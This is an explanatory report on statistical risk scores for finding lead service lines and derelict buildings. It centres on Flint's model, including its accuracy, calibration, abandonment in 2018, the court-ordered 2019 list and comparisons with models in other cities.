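# Machine-learning risk scores for municipal infrastructure repair: accuracy, fairness and oversight

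## What is a repair risk score, and how does a city use one?

A repair risk score is a statistical model's estimate of the chance that a particular building, pipe or other asset has a particular defect. Water utilities use these scores to identify houses that are probably supplied through a lead pipe, and city housing departments use them to identify buildings that may be abandoned and decaying. They rank sites by score so that crews and inspectors can start where they are most likely to find a problem.

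The order in which a city inspects sites matters when defects are hidden and it can afford to inspect only some of the sites. Flint, Michigan, was in this position in 2016, after corroding pipes had put lead into its tap water. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a city of 55,893 land parcels with no dependable record of its pipe materials. A dig that uncovered harmless copper still cost about $2,500. Digging at every parcel would have cost about $140 million before any pipes were replaced, but the state and federal governments had provided only a little over $125 million for the whole programme.

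### Lead service lines and the federal deadline

A service line is the pipe that joins a building to the water main. Its public side runs from the main to the property line, and its private side runs from there into the building. The two sides may be made of different metals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the rules for both. Under its definitions (EPA, 2024), a line with lead in any portion counts as a lead line. Utilities must also replace galvanised pipe that is or ever was downstream of lead, because they have to treat it as hazardous. If nobody has established what a line is made of, it counts as unknown.

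American utilities laid lead pipe from the late 1800s into the 1950s, partly because it resists corrosion. Federal law didn't ban it until 1986. Lead is a neurotoxin that can stunt children's development. About 4 million homes and businesses still get their water through lead lines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026), and utilities have reported the material of one service line in five as unknown. Replacing a line usually costs between $8,000 and $15,000.

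EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024), better known as the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements (LCRI), sets a deadline for the search. Utilities already had to file a first inventory of their service lines by 16 October 2024. By 1 November 2027, they must file a fuller baseline inventory and a replacement plan that explains how they will decide which lines to replace first. They must then replace an average of 10% of the lines due for replacement each year, with the first check on that average at the end of 2030. Lines of unknown material count towards the total on which the 10% is based, so a utility that has not identified its pipes has more lines to deal with.

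EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026) confirms that most utilities have until 31 December 2037 to identify every unknown line. They must also finish the replacements by then. A utility can ask for more time if lead and hazardous galvanised lines make up more than about 39% of its connections. These dates also depend on the courts, because water utilities have challenged the rule. The Trump administration has defended it. *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026), a press release from NRDC, an environmental group on the government's side of the case, gave 30 September 2026 as the hearing date.

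The other main use of these scores is for buildings. Cities rank properties that are vacant, abandoned or deteriorated (VAD), though they disagree about exactly which properties qualify. *Lessons from a human-in-the-loop machine learning approach* (Liang, Brainerd and colleagues, 2024) explains that cities do this because VAD properties lower the value of neighbouring homes, bring in little tax and cost a good deal to secure, mow and demolish. It adds that the usual way of finding them is to drive around block by block.

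### From records to a ranked list

The process runs in a loop, which EPA described in a two-page guide for utilities in March 2025. It starts with the facts the city or utility already holds about each site, such as the year of construction, assessed value, location and earlier test results. Old utility paperwork can help. Flint officials found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement, and Chicago's water staff are searching millions of work orders for clues about lines they cannot identify. A housing department uses different records. For Savannah, Georgia, Liang and colleagues used code violations, tax arrears, crime reports and property values. The data go into one table, with a row for each site and a column for each fact.

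The modellers also need example sites where the answer has already been established. For a service line, a crew has to dig down to the pipe, or an inspector has to look at the private side where it enters the basement. Buildings are harder to label because no single observation settles whether one is a VAD property. In Savannah, four housing officials labelled 300 parcels by reading their attributes off a spreadsheet, so the model there was trained to reproduce the officials' judgement.

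Fitting a model then means finding the rule that best predicts the known answers from the table's columns. Three kinds of model are common in this work.

Logistic regression gives each input a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a site, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)). In an invented example, every house starts at −3, construction before 1950 adds 4, and an index card recording copper subtracts 2. An old house with no such card totals 1, which gives a 73% chance of lead. The same house with a copper card totals −1, which gives 27%, and a newer house with no card has about a 5% chance. The method is easy to inspect, but an input's weight doesn't change with the other inputs unless the modeller adds combinations by hand.

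A random forest accounts for combinations of factors automatically. It has several hundred decision trees, each of which splits the checked examples into smaller and smaller groups (built before 1950 or after, then taxes paid or unpaid) until most sites in each group have the same answer. Each tree uses a different random portion of the data, and the score is the share of trees that classify the site as defective. Liang and colleagues preferred this method to logistic regression because it was more accurate and because VAD status tends to depend on combinations of factors, such as crime and unpaid tax.

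Gradient-boosted trees are also a collection of decision trees, but the software builds them one after another. The first tree gives a crude estimate, and each later tree corrects some of the remaining error. The software then adds up the trees' outputs and converts the sum into a probability. In Flint, Abernethy and colleagues compared a boosted model called XGBoost with a random forest and a form of logistic regression. XGBoost performed slightly better than the random forest, and both performed clearly better than the regression.

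Comparisons like this are useful only if the test sites are new to the model, because a model can closely match the examples it learned from and still do badly elsewhere. So modellers hold back part of the data (a quarter in the Flint comparison), fit the model to the rest, and count how often it is right on the part they held back. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held back each time.

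After that, the model scores every unchecked site, the software sorts the list, and crews work down it until the money runs out. Their findings go into the table as new checked examples, and the modellers refit the model.

That last step can introduce bias if crews visit only the sites with the highest scores. All the new examples then come from places already rated as likely to have problems, and nobody finds out whether the lower scores were wrong. This is called selection bias in labels. Flint's first excavations had this problem because officials chose homes where they presumed lead was overwhelmingly likely, and most of the homes were in three neighbourhoods. Abernethy and colleagues therefore proposed separate rules for replacement and inspection. Replacement crews would go straight to the homes with the highest probabilities. Inspection crews would visit a partly random selection,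 weighted towards homes where the model's predictions were uncertain, because inspecting those homes provides more information for improving the model.

### Measuring a score: 10,000 homes

Suppose a model flags some homes in a city of 10,000 as likely to have lead lines. Its recall is 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the homes that have them. Its false-positive rate is 20%, so it also flags 20% of the homes that do not. How useful those flags are also depends on the base rate, the share of all homes in the city that have lead lines.

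| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with lead | 5,000 | 500 |
| Lead homes flagged | 4,000 | 400 |
| Lead-free homes flagged | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Hit rate among flagged homes | 80% | 17% |
| Lead homes missed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of unflagged homes with lead | 20% | 1.3% |

The hit rate is the share of visited sites where the crew finds the defect. Where half the homes have lead, a crew that visits every flagged home finds it four times in five. Where 5% do, the same model sends the crew to 2,300 homes and 1,900 of the visits turn up nothing. The model is no worse in the second city. Lead-free homes are simply so common there that a fifth of them far outnumber the homes with lead. In general:

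hit rate = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

So a hit rate means little without the base rate. A crew choosing homes at random would have a hit rate of 50% in the first city and 5% in the second. The model's hit rate is 1.6 times that of random selection in the first city, where lead is common, and about 3.5 times in the second, where it is rare, even though far more of the second crew's digs find no lead.

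AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen defective site above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so if the model in the table could only flag a home or not, its AUC would be 0.80 in both cities. (Given one lead home and one sound home, it flags only the lead home 64% of the time and treats the two alike 32% of the time, and a tie counts as half.) Ignoring the base rate makes AUC convenient for comparing models but rather poor for planning a dig. AUC also covers the whole list, whereas a city with money for 500 visits cares only about the top 500 places. With a finely graded score, the hit rate among those 500 is normally higher than among all the flagged homes.

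A model is well calibrated when its predicted chances match observed frequencies. About 30 of every 100 homes with a score of 30% should have lead. A model can rank homes well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a utility fits the model in the first city, where it correctly gives flagged homes an 80% chance of lead, and then applies it unchanged in the second. If recall and the false-positive rate carry over, the AUC is still 0.80, but only 17% of the homes given an 80% chance have lead.

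A crew working down a list can still use inflated scores, because it needs only the order. Other decisions need the actual probability. Abernethy and colleagues describe a cheaper way to check pipes in Flint, using a truck with a water jet and a vacuum hose to open a small inspection hole for as little as $250. Inspecting first avoids a wasted $2,500 excavation whenever the pipe turns out to be sound. If every inspection succeeds, a $250 inspection saves money on average at homes where the chance of lead is below 90%. Above that, it costs less to excavate straight away. A utility with inflated scores would therefore skip the inspection too often.

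### Four uses of one score

Cities do at least four different things with a score, and a mistake costs something different in each.

Scoring errors do the least harm when a city uses the scores to choose where to inspect. A false alarm leads to one extra visit, which corrects the error and adds a checked example to the data. A home with a wrongly low score waits longer for inspection. EPA suggests that utilities vary the inspection method with the score, using excavation where lead is likely and a simple visual check where it is unlikely.

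When a city uses the score to decide where to replace pipes, a false alarm means a garden dug up and a bill for needless work. At Flint's prices, a crew that dug at every flagged home in the table would waste about $625 for each lead line it found in the high-lead city, and nearly $12,000 in the low-lead city. A miss leaves a household drinking water from a lead pipe until a later round of replacements. The score measures only the chance of lead, but lead would do more harm in some households than in others. Flint chose its earliest replacement homes partly because pregnant women or children under six lived there, and replacement plans under the LCRI are also expected to consider vulnerable groups.

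A utility can also use a score to declare a line safe without inspecting it. EPA encourages this. With the state regulator's approval, a utility may use a model to record unknown lines as non-lead and so avoid digging at every home. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (Sohail, 2026) documents that utilities in New York State have already filed model outputs as the recorded material of many lines. False alarms matter much less here than misses, since they only leave a sound pipe on the list for checking. The LCRI requires utilities to send a yearly notice to everyone served by a lead, hazardous galvanised or unknown line (EPA, 2024). A household with a wrongly cleared line gets no such notice, and no crew has a reason to come unless the line falls into the random validation sample that the utility must later check. In the table, 100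 of the 7,700 unflagged homes in the low-lead city have lead, which some regulators might accept. In the high-lead city, one unflagged home in five has lead, and it would be indefensible to clear them all using the same model.

Risk scores for buildings, unlike those for other infrastructure, can lead to legal action against an owner. Savannah acquires a few dozen VAD properties a year to redevelop as affordable housing. It uses tax sales, public-nuisance declarations and eminent domain, the power of a government to take private property for public use. A false alarm may force an owner to defend their ownership of a building because of an out-of-date tax record or a neighbour's complaint. If the model misses a derelict house, the neighbours are left living beside it. Liang and colleagues limited their model to proposing candidates and left the choice of legal route to city staff, because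 it depends on factors that are hard to put in a table, such as which kinds of action each neighbourhood will tolerate.

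## Did the model find the lead pipes in Flint?

Flint is an unusually good place to check a risk score's predictions, because crews eventually dug at almost every active service line in the city. The city also stopped using the model for one year in the middle of the work, which allows a rough comparison of results with and without it. The model ranked homes well, but the first estimates of how much lead the city had were much too high, and the model probably gets too much credit for the programme's best year.

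### Poor records and hand-picked homes

In early 2016 the city had the index cards from its basement and a set of hand-annotated maps. Papers filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2016) that April give a tally of the recorded materials for active service lines: 53% copper, 18% galvanised, 8% lead and 21% with no material identified. Hardly anyone had compared these entries with a pipe. State inspectors and volunteers from the plumbers' union had looked at the private side of the line in more than 3,000 homes by June. Crews had seen both sides at only 36 homes, in a pilot that March, and 33 of those had lead or galvanised steel. (Flint replaced both metals, so "hazardous" covers both from here on.)

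Officials at the replacement programme, FAST Start, then picked 200 homes for the first large round. Abernethy and colleagues report that crews found lead on the public side in 165 of the first 171 digs, or 96%. Based on the city's records, only about 40% of those homes should have had lead anywhere in the line.

The records were wrong, and the homes were also unusual. Abernethy and colleagues later compared the records with the verified materials of nearly 6,800 lines. Of the 1,489 lines recorded as copper, 365 had a hazardous metal in at least one part. Of the 2,034 with no recorded material, only 152 were copper throughout. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, concluded that many records were wrong almost as often as they were right. They still used the records as an input to the model, which was sensible because even unreliable records helped considerably in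 predicting a line's material. A line recorded as copper was copper about three times in four, compared with about one time in thirteen for a line with no recorded material.

The homes were unusual because officials had favoured addresses with high lead readings at the tap and homes with veterans or elderly people, as well as the households with young children or pregnant women.

The university team building the model, led by the computer scientist Jacob Abernethy and the marketing professor Eric Schwartz, saw the 96% as a warning. Congress was debating more than $100 million for Flint at the time. In November 2016 the team estimated that between 20,600 and 37,100 lines needed replacing, and Michigan Ross, the business school where Schwartz teaches, said up to 75% of homes were still exposed.

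The final counts are much lower than the estimate. According to City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone*, crews excavated at about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lines, cut off another 1,380 from the water system, and found copper at the rest. That makes the hazardous share 36% if none of the disconnected lines were hazardous and 41% if all of them were. Some of the gap comes from empty houses, about a third of the city's homes, although the team tried to allow for them. The team had also corrected the city's records using digs at hand-picked homes, which would push an estimate upwards. The paper records were unreliable for any one house but about right on the overall share. They listed 26% of lines as lead or galvanised and 21% as unknown, so the true share had to be between 26% and 47% if the known entries were correct on average.

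### How the 2018 system chose homes

The team needed to dig at ordinary homes to learn about them, but full excavation was too expensive. It persuaded FAST Start to use hydrovac trucks, which dig with water jets and a vacuum, to open small holes at the curb box, where the public and private sides of the service line meet. The holes were mostly on city land, so crews often didn't need a resident's permission. FAST Start gave the team wide discretion over where to send the trucks. The team drew some representative samples and also targeted homes it particularly wanted to learn about.

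The sample still had gaps, because hydrovac can't get through driveways or pavement and 20% to 25% of attempts failed for that reason. By the end of September 2017, though, workers had seen the pipes at 6,506 homes.

The system that Abernethy and colleagues published in 2018 works through the city in rounds. It starts with a table of every property's age, value, location and building type, its old pipe record, and any water tests or basement inspections. XGBoost, the boosted-tree software, is trained on the checked homes and then estimates the probability of lead in every other home's service line, separately for the public and private sides. Age, value and location were the most informative inputs. Cheaper homes and homes built during or before the Second World War were more likely to have lead on the public side.

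A second statistical layer, a hierarchical Bayesian model, then adjusts those predictions by area. Some voting precincts had hundreds of checked homes and some had almost none, and a precinct's own hit rate is unreliable after only two digs. The model therefore pulls each precinct's estimate towards the city average, most strongly where there is least evidence. In a simplified, invented example, the city average is 40% and the model gives that average the weight of ten digs. A precinct where crews have dug twice and found lead both times gets an estimate of (2 + 4) ÷ (2 + 10), or 50%. A precinct with 180 finds in 200 digs gets (180 + 4) ÷ (200 + 10), or 88%, close to its own rate of 90%. The real model starts from the XGBoost prediction for each home and also takes account of geography and of similarities between homes.

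The inspection rule, which selects homes partly at random but favours uncertain ones, is a version of importance-weighted active learning. In the standard form of this method, each result counts in inverse proportion to the home's chance of selection, so a home with a one-in-ten chance of being picked counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be picked. This stops the over-sampled homes from distorting the model.

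In simulation, the rule concentrated inspections on homes with about a 70% chance of having a hazardous line. Always inspecting the riskiest homes found hazardous lines 91% of the time, and random inspection 63%, but neither saved as much money as the rule.

The replacement rule is "greedy", meaning it picks the homes with the highest probabilities. The results of both kinds of visit are then used in the next round.

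FAST Start never ran the whole procedure in this form. The published results for the two rules come from a simulation that replayed the programme on homes already known to have hazardous or safe lines, with the algorithm choosing the order. In the replay, 98% of the first 4,500 replacement visits reached a hazardous line, compared with 81% of the visits FAST Start actually made. This pool of homes favoured the algorithm, because more than three-quarters of them had hazardous lines and the algorithm could leave the harder cases until last. The team got a similar hit rate in a simulated city of 48,000 homes, but it had to estimate the pipe materials there with another model based on the same digs.

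### The accuracy figures, and two that look swapped

Abernethy and colleagues tested XGBoost by repeatedly hiding a random quarter of the checked homes. Its AUC averaged 0.939. On one hidden set of 1,606 homes, it classified 91.6% correctly.

The paper reports a true-positive rate (also called recall) of 97%, but later gives a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%. The 97% and 27% figures can't both be right, because a model that misses 27% of hazardous lines catches only 73%.

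Swapping the last two labels makes the published figures consistent. Among 1,000 homes, 775 of them hazardous, a model that misses 3% of the hazardous homes and wrongly flags 27% of the safe ones would flag 752 hazardous homes and 61 safe ones. It would classify 916 homes correctly and flag 813 in total, which matches the published accuracy of 91.6% and the paper's statement that the top 81% of homes were classed as hazardous. With the labels as printed, that accuracy would mean flagging only about 19% of homes.

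The model almost certainly missed few hazardous lines and raised a fair number of false alarms. About one in eight of the homes it classified as safe had a hazardous line. That rate comes from a group of homes where hazardous lines were very common, and it would be lower in a typical sample of Flint homes.

There are also reasons to expect a lower AUC in the rest of the city. The test used only homes where somebody had chosen to dig. The split was also random, so a test home's next-door neighbours could be in the training data, which makes the test easier on streets where one builder laid the same pipe to every house. Webb and colleagues recognised this problem, and by 2020 they were testing the model on whole neighbourhoods kept out of the training data, a practice called spatial cross-validation, but they give no AUC from those tests.

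### The city sets the model aside

At the end of December 2017, Flint signed a $5 million contract with AECOM, a large engineering firm, to run the replacement programme. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), by Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic, gives the fullest account of what followed. Through 2017, workers had checked 8,833 homes and replaced lines at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. From January to mid-December 2018, they checked 10,531 properties and found hazardous lines at 1,567, or 15%.

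In Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, Schwartz described a steeper fall in the rate, from 80% or 82% to 15%. The 80% or 82% figure is for homes that crews visited intending to replace the line, while the 70% appears to include homes where they only inspected. The 70% is the better comparison because the 2018 count covers every property explored.

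AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, blamed a bad handover. The firm had expected to start in October, alongside the outgoing team, but that team was gone by the time AECOM had a contract. Wong said AECOM received only a "heat map" of the city from the modellers. Schwartz said the university had offered a database with a probability for every address, and had sent Wong five emails between January and May 2018 without a reply.

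Wong also doubted that a model could identify the lead pipes. In a sworn statement quoted in Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes' dangerous lead pipes*, Wong reported knowing of no algorithm that could reliably predict the material of pipes laid over so many decades, and estimated that developing a model would cost up to $350,000. The cost objection is hard to credit, because the university team had been working for the city without charge. An appendix to Wong's own statement even contained a map based on the team's predictions. But Wong was right about the number of lines that needed replacing, which mattered in the same court case. Wong argued that it was no more than 18,000 when the university's published work put it above 20,000, and the final count was well under 18,000.

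The city's reasons were more political, and some were good. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted digging in every ward, and Wong said the administration didn't want to explain to a councillor why a district had no work. AECOM therefore drew ten zones across the city and began with about 600 addresses in each. Residents had also complained when crews dug at a neighbour's house and skipped theirs, so the mayor told crews to dig at every house in areas where they expected some lead.

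In mid-2018, crews found lead in lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes. The mayor dropped hydrovac and ordered full excavation everywhere, and the city planned to dig at every active water account. This meant programme managers didn't have to ask people to trust a computer model. "The citizens are just not going to trust that," Wong said. Their distrust was understandable, since officials had told Flint residents for two years that their water was fine.

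Even a city that plans to dig everywhere has to choose where to dig first, and none of this explains why crews did so little in the places with the most lead. Between January and August 2018, they dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found hazardous lines at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted lead at 80% of homes, they dug at 163 and found it at 156.

### An accidental test of the probabilities

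The 2018 digs test the model better than digs at sites it recommended would have, because the sites were chosen without it. Webb and colleagues compared predictions based on pre-2018 data with what crews found in the five precincts with the most digs and the five with the highest predicted rates.

| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Most digs* | | | |
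| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |
| *Highest predictions* | | | |
| 31 | 0 | 93% | – |
| 27 | 6 | 91% | 100% |
| 40 | 0 | 89% | – |
| 39 | 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |

(The 87% for precinct 39 can't be right as printed, since no whole number of finds in ten digs produces it.)

The model ranked precincts very well. Among the precincts where crews dug, every one with high predictions had a far higher share of hazardous lines than any with low predictions. But the model's probabilities were too high at the low end and too low at the high end. In the five precincts where crews dug most, it predicted about 300 hazardous lines and crews found about 130, almost all of them in precinct 48. In precinct 28, it gave homes an average 84% chance of having a hazardous line, and all 58 had one. If each home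 independently had an 84% chance, this would happen about four times in 100,000. Neighbouring homes aren't independent, so the real odds are less extreme, but the result is still unlikely to be luck.

Pulling precinct estimates towards the city average would produce this pattern, because it raises the low estimates and lowers the high ones. The lead-heavy training data may have added to the overestimates in the outer precincts, but it can't explain the underestimate in precinct 28. AECOM often dug whole blocks, so the homes it visited may not have been typical of their precincts.

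Abernethy and colleagues had reported good calibration in their 2018 paper, but they tested it on the kind of homes where FAST Start had been digging. The calibration error made little difference to the order of the list, but it would have misled anyone who used the scores to forecast how many lead pipes crews would find that year.

### The settlement and the 2019 list

Flint was working under a 2017 legal settlement with the local group Concerned Pastors for Social Action, NRDC and other plaintiffs. By late 2018 the mayor was publicising the number of holes dug, while the plaintiffs wanted to know how many lead pipes had come out. NRDC complained in *City Misleads Flint Residents* that more than 80% of that year's excavations had been at homes with copper lines. The state, which was paying for the work, threatened to suspend its reimbursements.

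The city relented in February 2019. Under the terms described in NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* (2019), the model would supply a list of up to 5,200 addresses, and crews had to finish those before digging anywhere else, with limited exceptions. A federal judge approved the change in March. The final list had about 4,000 homes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020).

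In 2019, the hit rate was 64% at listed homes and 3% at homes off the list, according to BlueConduit's *MLive* (2019), a summary of a report by the Michigan news outlet MLive. The modellers founded BlueConduit to sell their method, so the company had an interest in the result, although its summary cites a lawyer for the plaintiffs as the source for the jump from 15% to 64%.

According to the summary, crews had checked 3,863 homes and replaced 1,413 lines so far that year, an overall hit rate of 37%. If the rate was 64% at listed homes and 3% at the others, about 1,700 of the digs must have been at homes off the list. Some of them probably took place before the judge's order. Webb and colleagues describe 2019 as nearly a return to the old hit rates, which is fair for the listed homes but not for the programme as a whole.

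### How much of the difference was the model?

Webb and colleagues present these years as strong evidence that the model made the programme more efficient. However, crews were removing lead pipes as they went, so the homes left in 2018 differed from those available in 2017, which weakens a simple before-and-after comparison.

The final counts make it possible to correct for this roughly. Start with the 31,930 addresses and the 11,600 to 12,980 lines that were or may have been hazardous, subtract the homes that crews had checked and the lines they had replaced before each year began, and what remains is the hit rate that a crew picking unchecked homes at random could have expected. (The few digs in 2016 make little difference.)

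| Year | Actual hit rate | Expected from random picking |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, with the model | about 70% | 36–41% |
| 2018, without it | 15% | 23–29% |
| 2019, all homes | 37% | 30–41% |
| 2019, listed homes only | 64% | 30–41% |

Using only the homes that the settlement covered gives similar answers, about 24% for 2018 and 35% for 2019.

The growing scarcity of lead pipes explains only part of the fall in 2018. The programme did worse that year than it would have by choosing addresses at random, because it spent so much of its time in the outer wards. Comparing 2017 with 2018 therefore makes the model look better than it should, since the method of choosing homes in 2018 was unusually bad. A more natural comparison would be with an ordinary, sensible method.

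A sensible method of choosing homes could do very well in Flint without the model. Officials picked the first homes using old maps, water tests and knowledge of who lived there. Crews found hazardous lines at 33 of 36 homes in the pilot and lead at 165 of 171 in the first large round, both before the model had any real data. Madrigal reported that in 2018, too, the city's records, construction history and earlier digs indicated that the lead was concentrated in the older neighbourhoods at the centre.

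Abernethy and colleagues write that their modelling had less effect on the choice of homes for pipe replacement than on inspections, because replacement decisions were harder politically and logistically. Michael McDaniel, the retired general who ran FAST Start until late 2017, gave the model more credit. He told Bridge Michigan that its recommendations of neighbourhoods and streets had improved as the team added data. Both accounts can be true. The 70% figure for 2017 reflects the work of both the model and officials who already had a fair idea of where to look, and nobody can now separate their contributions.

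The contrast within 2019 is stronger evidence. It compares homes in the same year and under the same programme, and the model's list separated a group with a 64% hit rate from one with a 3% hit rate. The 2018 precinct figures support it, since the predictions came before the digs. The evidence lacks a comparison with a simple alternative, such as a list of unchecked homes sorted by age within each ward. The boosted trees' clear lead over logistic regression suggests that the model did more than add up a few obvious clues, but how many extra lead lines that would have meant in a season of digging is unknown.

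The authors' commercial interest is a reason to read their account carefully. Schwartz co-founded BlueConduit, and Jared Webb became its chief data scientist. The main counts are hard to falsify because the settlement required the city to report its excavations to the plaintiffs, but the company's description of them is less reliable. BlueConduit tells potential customers that digs had verified by 2019 that about 50% of Flint homes had lead or galvanised lines. Its own summary of the MLive report gives 9,448 replacements at 24,304 homes, or 39%.

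The model's estimates of the total improved as the digging went on. In a court filing in October 2018, Schwartz estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 homes had hazardous lines still to be found. The city had replaced 7,000 to 7,700 lines by then, which gives a total of roughly 12,000 to 14,000. That is close to the eventual total of 11,600 to 12,980 and far below the 20,600 to 37,100 estimated two years earlier.

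The 2018 programme was also partly meant to prove to every household what its pipe was made of. Digs at copper lines served that aim, even though they were wasted effort if the aim was to remove lead quickly. The settlement originally required excavations at 18,000 homes or more, and the parties later extended it to all 28,400 or so eligible homes. From then on, the city would have had to dig up most of those copper lines eventually.

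The harm done in 2018 was therefore mainly delay. Crews checked more than 10,000 properties that year, when perhaps 5,400 to 6,800 hazardous lines remained citywide. Madrigal concluded that crews using the earlier method might have removed nearly all of them by the end of the year. That is probably too optimistic, because some owners were hard to reach, but thousands of households did wait longer than necessary. Schwartz supported checking every line but wanted crews to start with the lines most likely to be hazardous.

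### How the programme ended

The judge at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan took the same view in 2020 and ordered Flint to dig at about 180 homes that the city wanted to skip. The homes were in two neighbourhoods, University Park and Smith Village, and the city wanted to skip them because most dated from the 1990s or later. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of them. The city had already dug at eight homes in those neighbourhoods, and three had needed new lines. The judge explained that the likelihood of finding lead affects which homes come first but doesn't excuse the city from digging at the rest.

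By then crews had excavated at 26,106 homes and replaced 9,736 lines. The city expected to finish within weeks, but the work took almost six more years. NRDC's *Flint case documents* shows two further rounds of enforcement and a March 2024 order partly granting the plaintiffs' request to hold the city in contempt. The State of Michigan's *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025) reports that by July 2025 crews had removed the last line covered by the settlement, after nearly 11,000 replacements and more than 28,000 excavations.

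Those totals imply that crews replaced lines at about 60% of the homes they reached after October 2020. That rate is surprisingly high for the end of a list sorted by risk, where almost all the lines should have been copper. Most likely, many high-risk homes were still waiting for reasons unrelated to their scores. Some owners refused permission or never answered. In 2019, BlueConduit, citing another MLive article, reported that work in the ward with the highest predicted rate (550 hazardous lines at 734 homes) was on hold until the city hired an archaeologist to oversee the digging.

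The settlement had also left out vacant homes and let owners refuse replacement, according to Inside Climate News' *Flint Completes Required Lead Pipe Replacements*. The city went on to replace roughly 500 more lead lines outside the agreement. It removed the last known active one on 31 July 2026, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026), a statement from Michigan's environment department (EGLE). In the first half of 2026, 90% of the samples in the city's official lead test were at or below 3 parts per billion, compared with a federal limit of 15. Many residents still didn't trust the water that July, according to Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (2026).

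The city cut off the water lines of owners who kept refusing an inspection or whom it couldn't find. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reported that crews disconnected the last property whose owner wouldn't allow an inspection on the same Friday that they inspected the last line. Anyone who wants the water back at one of those addresses will have to pay for the inspection, and for a new line if the old one is lead.

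## Why do building records often predict badly what lies underground?

The Flint model ranked homes well using property records, an unreliable archive of pipe cards and several thousand digs. Models using similar records in other cities have mostly scored lower, and so did a second model in Flint. One reason is that a building's age and value are only indirect clues to the pipe beneath it. Another is that the records are often wrong or missing. Homes that crews have checked also tend to differ from unchecked ones, so a model can learn a pattern that doesn't hold in the rest of the city. The usual accuracy test includes near neighbours of the test homes in the training data, which inflates many published scores.

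### Two models of one city

Pierre Goovaerts built a geostatistical model of Flint's service lines in 2017 and later checked it against 26,750 excavations covering about half of the city's tax parcels. Sohail, who reviews this work, reports that the model's AUC was 0.9 for copper and galvanised pipe but only 0.6 for lead, which is barely better than guessing.

The model used kriging, which estimates the value at an unsampled spot from the samples around it, usually giving closer ones more weight. Goovaerts then tried a compositional version, which treats the chances of lead, copper and galvanised steel as shares of one total, so evidence for one metal counts against the others. The AUC for lead rose from 0.6 to 0.8. Goovaerts made this change after the excavations, so the 0.8 doesn't measure forecasting accuracy as the 0.6 did.

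Abernethy and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.939 for their Flint model. Both results can be right, because the two models predicted different things. Abernethy's team counted a home as positive if either side of the line was lead or galvanised. Among the nearly 6,800 lines they compared with the city's records, 2,712 had a galvanised private side joined to a public side of copper or lead, and in 2,644 of those 2,712 the public side was lead. A model that could recognise homes with galvanised pipe had therefore usually found lead on the public side too, and could score well without telling the metals apart. The side of the line being predicted also matters. Only 239 of the nearly 6,800 lines had lead on both sides, so a model trained to predict private-side lead would have few examples to learn from.

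The tests also differed. Abernethy's test homes came from the same neighbourhoods as the training homes, while Goovaerts's excavations covered far more of the city and mostly took place after 2017. Kriging also relies mainly on nearby data, while XGBoost could combine a home's age, value and old pipe record. Without a test of both models on the same homes, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

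### Old pipes under new buildings

A building's construction year is the most obvious clue to what its pipe is made of, but the pipe may be older than the building. Sohail found that crews and inspectors in New York City had identified lead at 1.45% of the addresses they checked in buildings from 1980 to 2000. In buildings from after 2000, the rate was 2.98%, based on 13,683 addresses. Federal law had banned lead pipe by then, so the rate should have kept falling. The most likely explanation is that developers cleared old lots and connected the new buildings to lines already in the ground. A rule that treats newer buildings as safer would rank those addresses last.

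Replacement causes the opposite error, because the lead line to an old house may have been removed years ago without anyone updating the record. In about 2018, analysts in Pittsburgh modelled the city's lead lines using installation dates, property data and the recorded material of neighbouring lines. The neighbouring lines' material was the best predictor. From the 3,047 records with any information on replacements, the analysts estimated that about 10.5% of the lead lines had been replaced, but they found no property characteristic that predicted which ones.

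So they applied the same 10.5% everywhere and counted a line as lead if its remaining chance was at least 50%. A line that had almost certainly once been lead kept a chance of nearly 90%, so it was still counted as lead. The correction therefore removed few of the lines it was meant to remove. This gave a total of about 39,000 lead lines, or 56% of residential customers. McLaughlin's *PWSA Lead Team and the University of Pittsburgh Collaborate on Machine-Learning Model*, a later press release from the Pittsburgh Water and Sewer Authority (PWSA), gives a figure of approximately 8,000 homes with lead lines. Replacements in the intervening years presumably explain some of the difference, but they can hardly account for all 31,000 lines.

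The same model correctly classified 78% of 1,573 recently inspected lines. However, 1,214 of those lines had a history of lead, so labelling every line "lead" would have been correct 77% of the time. The model's AUC of 0.80 is better evidence that it could distinguish lines with a history of lead from the others.

### Missing records and mistaken inspections

The City of Flint's *Summary Report* (2016) warned that the city's records usually covered the public side of a water service line and left out the private side. A card marked "copper" could therefore be correct about the pipe under the street without showing what the pipe under the garden was made of. Pittsburgh relied on sheets that staff had filled in when a building was new, and McLaughlin acknowledges that some were lost, damaged or out of date.

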